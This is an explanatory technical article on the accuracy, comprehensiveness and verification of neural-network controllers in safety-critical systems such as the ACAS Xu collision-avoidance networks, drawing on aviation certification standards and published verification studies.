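# Interpretability and Fault Tolerance of Neural-Network Controllers in Safety-Critical Systems

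## Neural networks in control loops and how safety-critical software is approved

A neural-network controller is a program that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. Its behaviour comes from training on examples or simulated trials, whereas a conventional controller follows rules written by a programmer. Engineers have built neural-network controllers for drones, satellites, cars and industrial processes. Some of these systems are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill people or do serious damage. In such a system, the controller's commands have to be right (accuracy) across all the conditions it is meant for (comprehensiveness), and the machine has to stay safe when some part of it is faulty (fault tolerance). Much of the difficulty is having to demonstrate all this to a regulator before the system is used. One proposed remedy is interpretability, the degree to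 which a person can understand how a controller produces its commands and predict what it will do.

### The control loop

A living-room thermostat is part of a control loop. The room is the plant, which is the physical thing being controlled. A thermometer, the sensor, measures the air temperature. The controller compares the reading with the set temperature and switches the boiler on or off. The boiler and its radiators are the actuator, the part that acts on the plant. As the room warms, the thermometer's reading rises, and the controller uses the new reading to choose its next command. This effect of a command on later measurements is called feedback.

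An autopilot that holds an airliner at a set altitude has the same parts. The aircraft is the plant, a pressure altimeter is the sensor, the flight computer is the controller, and the actuator is a motor that moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. The elevator affects altitude indirectly, by tilting the nose, which changes the rate of climb. The altimeter shows the full result only some seconds later, after the computer has issued many more commands.

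Computers run such loops in steps of a fixed length T. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes this scheme for a controller that contains neural networks. At time jT, the controller samples the plant's state, s_j, and starts to compute a command, u_{j+1}. The actuators hold that command from time (j+1)T to (j+2)T, while the plant's state changes according to s′(t) = f(t, s(t), u(t)). The next state the controller samples depends partly on its earlier commands.

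A wrong command pushes the plant the wrong way, and it may also carry the loop into situations that correct commands would never have reached and that nobody trained or tested the controller on. Open-loop analysis can miss this because it only checks a network's outputs on given inputs. Closed-loop analysis tracks how the network's outputs affect its later inputs.

### Where the network sits

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones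 (supervised learning) or until behaviour in trial runs earns a high score (reinforcement learning). Zhang and Li (2019) point out in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that if training stops before the network goes into use, the weights stay fixed and the network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

Some networks command the actuators directly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a racing drone whose control network has three layers of 64 neurons. The network receives an estimate of the drone's position and motion and sends commands to the motors 500 times a second, with no conventional controller in between. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) describes a network that turns InnoCube, a 4.2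 kg satellite. Gyroscopes measure the rotation, and once a second the network sets the torque of three reaction wheels, flywheels whose acceleration turns the satellite the opposite way. Both networks are experimental. The satellite also has a "safety cage", a separate monitor that switches the network off when the telemetry leaves preset limits.

Other networks replace a lookup table (a stored list giving the command for each of a finite set of situations) or a slower algorithm. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how a compact network replaced the heavy computation behind a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins proposed it as a low-risk trial because the pilot can ignore the advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the company have agreed on what evidence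 would show that it complies with the rules.

A network may also be used only for perception. PilotEye, from the company Daedalean, detects other aircraft visually. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that Daedalean was working on certification with both the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA. In October 2025, the US pilots' association AOPA wrote that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation. A perception network issues no commands, but its errors enter the control loop as false measurements. The racing drone also uses one to detect the gates in the camera image. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted crashes less well than lap times because it did not accurately model the errors that vision introduced into the position estimate.

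Networks that keep learning during operation are still the exception. Zhang and Li cite NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, an older project that combined training before flight with training during operation. In a later project, the Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy, a reinforcement-learning agent was to adjust a conventional controller's signals aboard a European Space Agency satellite. Djebko and colleagues report that full control by the agent was tested only in simulation and on the ground. The FAA will at first consider approving only networks that stay fixed after deployment.

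### Faults, errors and failures

*Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) distinguishes between failures, faults and errors, which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. A failure is a departure from the service that people require of the system, and is visible from outside it. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a broken component, a design mistake, improper operation or an electromagnetic disturbance. An error comes between the two, and is the part of the system's internal state that the fault has damaged.

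Rushby describes a system that passes through states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and behaves correctly until it enters sₙ. The failure appears at sₙ, but its cause may lie in an earlier state s_j, where a fault became active and produced a latent error that persisted through every later state. Fault tolerance means detecting and correcting that error before it affects the system's external behavior. In the altitude loop, ice might block the altimeter's air inlet (the fault), the flight computer would then store a wrong altitude (the error), and the aircraft would drift off its assigned level (the failure). These labels depend on the system boundary, so a wrong reading is a failure of the altimeter but a fault within the autopilot as a whole.

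Rushby also counts mistakes in design and implementation as faults, and these matter most for neural networks. For example, training might leave a network with the wrong response to one rare geometry of two approaching aircraft. The hardware carries out the network's arithmetic correctly, but every copy of the controller has the design fault in its weights from the day it is installed. The fault stays dormant until an encounter with that geometry activates it.

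### How rare a failure must be

In civil aviation, the more severe a failure is, the less likely it must be. European rules for large aeroplanes, as summarised by the training company Sassofia (2024), limit the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour by starting from a target for all the aircraft's systems together of less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the target equally among them. Because the 100 is a round assumption, the figure is best read as a convention with a sensible reason behind it.

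The rules call such a failure "extremely improbable", which, according to another summary from Sassofia (2024), means that engineers do not expect it during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours, so at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of these failures is 0.09. Designers must also assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is.

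The most reliable of the racing drone's networks completed 38 of 43 real flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the mishaps to development work or hardware. That is a good record for a machine flown at its physical limits, but it is far from a standard measured in failures per billion hours.

### Tracing requirements to code

A failure rate per hour makes sense for valves and wiring, which wear out at speeds that engineers can estimate. Software faults come from design rather than wear, so the standards for critical software govern how people write and check it, and they are stricter where failure would have worse consequences. The aviation standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from E up to A, and level A applies where a software failure could cause a catastrophic accident. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four "safety integrity levels". Zhang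 and Li note that verification takes more time and effort at higher levels. At high levels, the standard strongly recommends formal methods, which include mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements.

This method depends on tracing, which Zietsman (2026) describes for level A of DO-178C in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. Developers must be able to trace every system requirement through high-level and low-level software requirements to source code and tests, and every piece of source code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

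An autopilot might be required to warn the crew when the aircraft is more than 300 feet from its set altitude. A programmer writes a line that compares the deviation with 300, and testers try 299, 300 and 301. An inspector can trace the line back to the requirement, and if the requirement changes, everyone knows which line and tests to change. IEC 61508 also relies on linking safety requirements to design and tests.

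Training breaks the traceability chain in more than one place. People often train a network precisely because they cannot write down the full requirement. Instead, as Clavière and colleagues put it, they have a set of example data, which specifies the right answer only at individual points. Even where a full specification exists, training does not guarantee that the network meets it. Tracing backwards from a weight to a requirement also fails. A weight of 0.37 has that value only because training produced it, and it contributes a little to many outputs without corresponding to any one requirement.

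Code coverage also loses its use with neural networks. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code that never ran points to a missing test or a missing requirement. In a network every neuron takes part in every computation, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe.

A controller with fixed weights gives the same command for the same input every time, but there is no written reason for that command. Zietsman attributes the break to AI systems being non-deterministic, which fits chatbots, whose software samples words at random, but not these controllers. Regulators are working on substitutes for the lost trace, though EASA's rules for AI were still proposals in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

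### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, a newer approach to the job that the alerting system TCAS now does on large airliners. The family is still being developed. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reported in April 2026 on FAA flight tests of an uncrewed-aircraft system that uses ACAS X.

ACAS Xu uses seven inputs to describe an encounter between two aircraft, the "ownship" that carries the system and an "intruder". *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of values that the current tables hold for each input.

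| Input | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 41 |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | 39 |
| ψ | intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading | 39 |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 12 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 12 |
| τ | time until the two lose vertical separation | 10 |
| a_prev | previous advisory | 5 |

For horizontal manoeuvres, the output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

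The advisories come from lookup tables that engineers computed in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next situations with given probabilities and costs, and calculated the expected cost of every advisory in every situation. In flight, the computer rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point, looks up the costs of the five advisories and issues the one with the lowest cost. Some papers reverse the sign, so the best advisory has the highest score. Because sensors are imprecise, the system can also evaluate several possible states, weight each by its likelihood and choose the advisory with the lowest average cost.

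The grid makes the tables very large. Multiplying the first six rows gives about 90 million situations. With one table for each previous advisory and five costs per entry, the tables hold more than two billion numbers and take up several gigabytes. An earlier version began at hundreds of gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) started from a copy downsampled by a factor of 180, which still took over 2 GB. They estimated that older certified avionics could hold a table under 120 MB, and certifying new computer hardware is slow and expensive.

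They proposed training a neural network to reproduce the table's scores and carrying only its weights on board. A single large network took fifty times as long to evaluate as the table, which is a problem when the system may have to respond to up to 30 intruders within one second. Julian and colleagues therefore split τ into nine intervals, combined these with the five previous advisories and trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the five remaining inputs and returns five scores. *Reluplex* (2017), an early study of how to prove properties of such networks, examined a version in which every network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each network has 13,305 weights and offsets, or about 600,000 across all 45, and *Reluplex* gives the total memory as less than 3 MB.

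The 45 networks are a research proposal, and the tables remain the certified logic. ACAS Xu is a favourable test of whether anyone could approve a trained controller, because the tables give the intended advisory at every grid point, whereas most networks can be checked only against scattered examples. Training still does not guarantee that a network will match the tables at those points or give sensible advisories between them.

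Each advisory also affects the next one in two ways. It turns the aircraft, which changes the distance and angles that the sensors measure a second later. It also becomes a_prev, which determines which network computes the next advisory. A mistaken "weak left" therefore changes both the measurements and the network that processes them.

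## What it means for a controller to be accurate

Calling a controller accurate can mean three things. Average accuracy means that the network's outputs are close to the correct ones on average over a set of test cases. Accuracy in critical states means that the outputs are close in situations where a mistake is dangerous. Closed-loop accuracy means that the plant behaves as intended when the network's commands affect the measurements the network later receives. Safety depends on closed-loop accuracy, but training mostly optimizes average accuracy. A network can do well on average and still do badly in critical states. The closed loop can also misbehave even when the network is nearly correct in every state.

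### Good averages and bad turns

Only the order of the five ACAS Xu scores determines which advisory the aircraft gets. Suppose higher scores are better, and the table gives "weak left" −1.00 and "clear of conflict" −1.10, while a network gives them −1.06 and −1.04. Each score is off by only 0.06, but the advisory changes from a turn to no turn.

Julian and colleagues ran into this when they trained their single large network to minimise mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its scores and the table's. In many states the best two scores are close together, and the network reproduced only 72 to 74% of the table's turn advisories. They then raised the penalty for any error that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's. The retrained network reproduced 90 to 94% of the turns. Its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of all grid points, so its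 error rate on turns was three to five times its overall error rate.

The gap is wider in the 45 small networks that most researchers study. Boniol and colleagues took one network for each of the five previous advisories and compared it point by point with the current tables.

| Network | Agreement where the table gives "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table gives a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 57.4% |
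| 2 | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 59.9% |

If 95% of states needed no action, network 1 would agree with the table in about 96% of all states but miss more than 40% of the turns.

In these figures, a weak left in place of a strong left counts as a mismatch, although it may do no harm. Boniol and colleagues also picked the five networks arbitrarily. The tables may have changed too, since Julian and colleagues worked from one with 120 million grid points in total, whereas each of the five current tables has about 90 million. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from newer tables rather than poor training. But both studies found that the networks reproduce turns less faithfully than the overall figure implies.

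Networks are least accurate in rare and intricate regions, partly because training reduces the total error over all examples. Most of the examples are "clear of conflict" states, which are easy to fit because the same advisory is correct across large regions. Turn advisories occupy narrow regions where a small change in angle or distance changes the correct advisory. A network needs many neurons to place all those boundaries correctly, and doing so reduces the total error only slightly.

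Sudden jumps in the scores add to the difficulty, because these networks are continuous functions and can only approximate a jump with a steep slope. Julian and colleagues traced one jump to a penalty in the table that lowers the score of "clear of conflict" while an alert is active and the two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty stops abruptly at the edge of that region. The network blurred the edge and also made errors far from it, because all states share the same weights. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back with a formula after the network had run, which improved the fit across the whole table.

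Angle inputs can also jump. An intruder directly behind the aircraft may be at +179 degrees one second and −179 degrees the next. It has hardly moved, but the network's input has gone from one end of its range to the other. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two simplified open-source systems related to ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The vertical system has no angle inputs, and its networks' error rate on the grid points was ten to a hundred times lower. Each vertical network also had 75 times as many training points, so angles may not fully explain the difference. Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump, but they have not yet tried this.

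Training networks to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing all five scores cut the share of wrong grid points by a factor of ten or more in the smaller vertical networks. But these networks no longer provide the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when the intruder's position is uncertain.

Christensen and colleagues require agreement at every grid point, which is much stricter than requiring a high percentage of matches. Their best networks matched at least 97% of the points, and a small table of exceptions, called a Safety Net, corrected the rest.

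### A loop that fails on small errors

Even a network with small errors in every state can spoil a control loop. Take a plant whose state is a single number x, the deviation from where it should be, and let u be the command:

next x = 1.1x + u

Without control, the deviation x grows by 10% per step. The ideal command, u = −0.6x, makes the next deviation 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at every step.

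Now let a network imitate this command imperfectly:

- when x is within 0.09 of zero, u = −0.05x
- when x is above 0.09, u = −0.6x + 0.0495
- when x is below −0.09, u = −0.6x − 0.0495

The two pieces meet without a jump because both formulas give −0.0045 at x = 0.09. Close to zero, the network's command differs from the ideal one by 0.55 times the size of x, which is at most 0.55 × 0.09 = 0.0495. Further out, the difference is exactly 0.0495. The error is therefore at most 0.05 in every state.

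Close to zero, however, the loop now follows next x = 1.1x − 0.05x = 1.05x, so the deviation grows by 5% per step. Above 0.09 it follows next x = 0.5x + 0.0495, which leaves x unchanged at 0.099. Larger deviations shrink towards 0.099, and smaller positive ones grow towards it. The same happens on the negative side at −0.099.

| Step | Ideal, from x = 1 | Network, from x = 1 | Network, from x = 0.01 |
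|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5495 | 0.0105 |
| 2 | 0.2500 | 0.3243 | 0.0110 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.1272 | 0.0128 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0999 | 0.0163 |
| 50 | 0.0000 | 0.0990 | 0.0987 |

An error that is small compared with the largest commands can be large compared with the command required near x = 0. At x = 1 the right command is −0.6, so an error of 0.0495 hardly matters. At x = 0.05 the right command is −0.03, but the network outputs −0.0025, a twelfth of it. The correction must exceed 0.1x to stop the deviation from growing, and near zero the network supplies only half of that.

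Whether this counts as a failure depends on the specification. If x were an airliner's altitude deviation in thousands of feet, the aircraft would settle 99 feet from its assigned altitude and would not trigger an alarm set at 300 feet. If the specification requires the deviation to shrink to zero, the controller violates it from every starting point except zero.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu loop

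A controller can also disagree with its reference and perform better in closed-loop simulation. Julian and colleagues ran their large network, the one with the 2.02% disagreement, through 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors. It had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.55 for the table. They credit the network's smooth transitions between grid points, where the table rounds. The first set of 45 small networks did worse than an updated table, with a rate of 1.85 against 1.47. Their rate fell to 1.45 only after two changes to the training.

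Simulations can estimate how often collisions occur, but they can miss rare ones. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, aimed to cover every encounter the 45 networks were meant to handle. They counted an encounter as a collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Every encounter had to start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

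Bak and Tran's method works backwards from collisions. They divide the set of all collision states into 1,267,200 pieces by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were closing vertically. For each piece, their program calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, runs the networks on those earlier states, and keeps only the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this process, going back one second each time. If no earlier states remain, that piece is safe. If the program reaches a permitted starting state, it has found a complete path to a collision.

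Bak and Tran made the number of states finite by rounding the measurements before passing them to the networks, at first to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Because rounding changes the controller, they took the paths they found and replayed them on the original networks without rounding. They also assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that follows every advisory immediately, all of which favour the system.

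The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that the original networks also produced. In one case, the ownship was flying at 114 feet per second, already clear of the path of an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The networks issued right-turn advisories for almost a minute, which turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. There would have been no collision without the system. In another case, with an intruder at only 390 feet per second, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump in the angle is the likely cause.

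Other cases are weaker evidence about the network's accuracy. In one, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get away. A perfect copy of the table might have done no better, and Bak and Tran suggest extending the range to fix this. In another, the aircraft passed 498.5 feet apart, barely inside the 500-foot limit.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the standards for the ACAS X family limit ground speed to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. The intruder exceeds that limit in three of the four collisions that Bak and Tran print in full, although all four lie within the range on which the networks were trained. The same limit weakens their positive result, because they proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, almost all of which are above 600 knots. They also proved the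 system safe for one pair of fixed speeds below the limit, 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder.

The prototype networks can cause collisions even in ideal conditions, and at least one of these collisions occurs at plausible speeds. Bak and Tran did not test the certified tables, and their search cannot measure how often such encounters would happen in service. For comparison, they ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations over the full range of speeds. An average batch contained 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but it took about 14 batches to find one collision when the aircraft were closing vertically.

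Later work has not settled the question for the full system. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for aircraft collision avoidance, which found that no tool was both complete and able to handle large problems. The ACAS Xu problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) are still open-loop. They consist of 186 checks, each testing whether a single network's outputs satisfy one of ten properties.

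Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, applied closed-loop analysis to a small network that steers a spacecraft to a rendezvous. They put the network into the equations of motion and approximated the closest approach to the target by polynomials in the starting position. Wherever a polynomial became too inaccurate, their program split the region in two. They then calculated limits on each polynomial's value that hold for every starting point in its region. Of the 35 resulting regions, 30 met the requirement of arriving within roughly 5 metres and 0.01 metres per second of the target, and these covered 92.2% of the starting area. The other five may also meet the requirement, because the calculated limits are wider than the true range. The 92.2% is strong evidence but not a proof, because the method estimates the polynomials'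 remaining error by extrapolation.

### Why errors compound in imitation

Many controllers learn by imitating an expert, which may be a human driver or a slower algorithm. Their training examples come from situations the expert got into. An expert driver rarely drifts to the edge of the road, so the examples rarely show how to get back from there.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a network can perform than the expert it imitates. Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert's, measured in the states the expert visits, and let a run last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The network's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. Roughly, this is because the network has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path at each of the T steps, and once it has left, it may go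 wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

A controller that acts once a second for ten minutes takes T = 600 actions. If it chooses the wrong action in one of every 10,000 states, an open-loop test predicts 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06 mistakes per run, while the closed-loop bound is 600² × 0.0001 = 36. That bound is a worst case, and a plant that recovers easily from mistakes will do much better, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

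Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network controls the plant, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the network reached, and these answers are added to the training data. The network is then retrained and the cycle repeats. The extra cost is then about uTε, where ε now measures errors in the states the network itself visits, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that, in the worst case, being able to question the expert brings no improvement over plain imitation.

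Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. Training by plain imitation on more laps from the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were similar and showed no recoveries. The kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long.

ACAS Xu avoids part of this problem because its networks train on every grid point of the table. A wrong turn can still take the aircraft into a region that the network learned badly, but not outside the range of the examples.

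The T² bound treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice among five advisories, but a steering angle or motor speed is never exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the plant is stable, meaning that it recovers from small disturbances by itself. The result applies to networks that give smooth, deterministic commands and learn only from recorded demonstrations. The proof uses two plants that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations. Any command rule the network learns to match the expert will destabilise one of them. If the plant may be unstable, like the one-variable loop above, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid the exponential growth.

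Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain imitation works well if the demonstrations are varied enough, and in their experiments, having the network issue several commands at a time also helped. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Issuing commands in batches has a drawback in a safety-critical loop, because the controller does not use new measurements until the batch is finished. The proof for stable plants depends on the learner having no model of how the plant responds, but engineers often have one.

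### What a bounded error can guarantee

Model predictive control uses that knowledge directly. At every step, the controller uses a model of the plant to find the best sequence of commands over a short period ahead, subject to limits such as a maximum speed. It issues the first command, measures the plant again and repeats the calculation. This takes a lot of computing, so engineers train networks to imitate the result. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) warns that a small imitation error does not in general guarantee that the plant stays within its limits or remains stable.

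*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a common way to get a guarantee. Engineers treat the network's error as a disturbance of limited size, like a gust of wind, and design the original controller to tolerate it. Then they train the network and certify that its error stays within the limit.

In the one-variable loop, with the ideal command and any error of up to 0.05, the size of the next x is at most 0.05 plus half the size of the current x. Over repeated steps, the error can therefore push the plant at most 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + … = 0.1 from its planned path. If x must stay between −1 and 1, the engineer plans for −0.9 to 0.9, which leaves a margin of 0.1 on each side. The faulty network above would pass, because it settles at 0.099.

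Guaranteeing that x returns to zero requires a limit on the error's size and also requires the error to shrink fast enough as x approaches zero. In this loop, the deviation x shrinks at every step if the error stays below some fixed fraction of x that is less than 0.5. The faulty network's error is 0.55x near zero, just over the limit. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* cites a stability test of this type, which uses both the largest error and the fastest rate at which the error changes. For some controllers, engineers can compute both numbers exactly before the system goes into use.

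The guarantee depends on the evidence that the network's error stays within the limit. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fixes the largest permitted error in advance, tightens the plant's limits to allow for that error, and alternates between training and checking until the network passes. The check is statistical, so there is still some probability that the error exceeds the limit somewhere, and the method is demonstrated in a numerical example, not on a physical machine. Other methods give limits that are certain to hold, but they require further assumptions. All of these methods also depend on how well the model describes the real plant.

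These methods suit commands that vary continuously. They are not easy to apply to ACAS Xu, where a tiny error in the scores can change the command from a strong left turn to a strong right turn, a jump of 6 degrees per second with no intermediate values.

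## What it means for a controller to be comprehensive

A bound on a network's error protects the plant only if the bound holds in every state the plant can reach. A comprehensive controller acts correctly in all of those states. To show this, engineers need completeness in three places.

- The specification is complete if it addresses every hazard. If it covers one intruder but not two, a controller can follow it perfectly and still hit the second aircraft.
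- The operating domain is complete if its authors foresaw every condition the controller will meet, such as an unusually fast intruder.
- The checking is complete if it covers every input in the domain, including those between test points.

Mathematical proof helps mainly with the checking.

### Every hazard addressed

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general safety standard, lists completeness among the properties that a design should have. As Zhang and Li paraphrase it, the design must address all the safety needs and constraints. Suppose an autopilot must warn the crew of an altitude deviation and hand over control if the altimeter fails. A design that only gives the warning is incomplete, however well the warning works. But a design can be complete with respect to its safety requirements even if those requirements leave out a hazard.

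Zhang and Li reviewed research published from January 2011 to November 2018 on testing and verifying neural-network control software. They searched six digital libraries, narrowed 950 papers down to 27, and added 56 more from reference lists. Of these 83 papers, 68 appeared since 2016. Four presented only general ideas, and Zhang and Li sorted the other 79 into five themes by main contribution.

| Theme | Papers |
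|---|---|
| Making networks interpretable | 31 |
| Robustness to wrong or maliciously altered inputs | 17 |
| Assuring safety properties, mostly by proof | 13 |
| Resilience to hardware and software failures | 11 |
| Measuring and ensuring the completeness of tests | 7 |

Zhang and Li then compared the papers with the properties that IEC 61508-3 requires in four phases of development. No paper addressed whether a design was complete with respect to its safety requirements. Several addressed the completeness of testing or verification, so the review's abstract lists completeness among the most studied properties. Zhang and Li expected more work on the completeness of designs as the field matured, and thought progress would depend on fully understanding how networks behave. Their search terms included "verification" and "risk assessment" but not "requirements", so they may have missed some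 work on specifications.

Christensen and colleagues cite a later systematic review of ways to certify machine learning, which also concluded that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. Formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on the system's architecture each met only some of the objectives. For a few applications, such as reading runway signs, developers have shown that machine learning can fit conventional aviation standards up to level C, the middle of the five levels. *Certified Neural Network Control Architectures* (2025), a review of controllers with mathematical guarantees, reports serious limits on verifying systems with many variables. All these methods start from stated requirements, so engineers still have to find the hazards that the requirements miss.

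### Every condition foreseen

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the range of conditions in which the controller is meant and approved to operate. Christensen and colleagues begin by describing how people will use their system. It gives pilots last-resort advice in European Class C airspace, where both aircraft broadcast their positions but do not coordinate their manoeuvres. The pilot decides whether the advice is safe to follow.

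The next step is to write down the limits. One style, borrowed from the car industry, includes weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. Christensen and colleagues instead give a range for each of the network's inputs. Engineers can take most of these ranges from the ACAS X standards, and a computer can check them. A file supplied with the networks lists each input's minimum, maximum and grid spacing.

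A monitor can then compare every measurement with its range during operation. If a value is outside its range, the rest of the system has to handle it, because nobody has checked the network's behavior there.

Checking each input against its own range can miss a dangerous combination. Under the standards, each aircraft may fly at up to 600 knots, but an intruder approaching from behind is expected to close at no more than 400 knots. An intruder flying at 600 knots behind an ownship flying at 100 knots closes at 500 knots, although both speeds are within range. Also checking the closing speed would catch this. No range check would detect a pilot's late reaction, because the network has no input for reaction time.

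The size of the operational design domain (ODD) also determines how much there is to check. In its guidance, EASA asks for evidence that a network is stable and robust across its whole ODD, including the edges. A narrow domain makes this evidence easier to produce, but the aircraft will leave the domain more often.

### Measuring how much the tests cover

Code coverage is of little use for a neural network because a single test can run all the code. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons that become active in at least one test. Zhang and Li credit *DeepXplore* with introducing the measure. *DeepTest* and *DLFuzz* generated tests to increase it, and *DeepGauge* added finer measures for neurons and layers. Zhang and Li caution that the generated tests may not match real conditions, such as driving in different weather.

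A small example shows how full neuron coverage can miss a fault. Take again the plant next x = 1.1x + u, and the imperfect controller that leaves it at a deviation of 0.099 instead of zero. Two ReLU neurons, a and b, and a direct link from input to output reproduce that controller exactly:

a = ReLU(x − 0.09)

b = ReLU(−x − 0.09)

u = −0.05x − 0.55a + 0.55b

A test at x = 1 activates a, and a test at x = −1 activates b, so these two tests reach 100% neuron coverage. Both give good results, because the deviation almost halves. The fault lies within 0.09 of zero, where both neurons are off, so a test that exposes it does not increase coverage.

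A stricter measure could require a test for each combination of active and inactive neurons. The tester would then have to try an input near zero, but might choose x = 0, where the command is correct. The example shows that a controller can have a serious fault despite high test coverage, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Proof for every input

Formal verification replaces separate test points with a proof that covers every input in a set. Suppose the requirement is that a deviation between −1 and 1 must still be between −1 and 1 at the next step. Putting the controller's command into the plant's equation gives:

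next x = 1.05x − 0.55a + 0.55b

The quickest method bounds each term separately. For x between −1 and 1, both a and b are between 0 and 0.91, so next x is at most 1.05 + 0.55 × 0.91 = 1.5505. This is above 1, but it does not prove a violation, because the bound combines x = 1 with b = 0.91, and b has that value only at x = −1.

Splitting the problem into cases removes this slack, because each neuron is either on or off and the formula is linear in each case.

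| Neurons | Range of x | Next x | Range of next x |
|---|---|---|---|
| a on, b off | 0.09 to 1 | 0.5x + 0.0495 | 0.0945 to 0.5495 |
| both off | −0.09 to 0.09 | 1.05x | −0.0945 to 0.0945 |
| a off, b on | −1 to −0.09 | 0.5x − 0.0495 | −0.5495 to −0.0945 |
| both on | impossible | – | – |

The next deviation is never larger than 0.5495, which proves the requirement.

Two neurons produce four cases, and the 300 neurons of one ACAS Xu network produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Clavière and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly.

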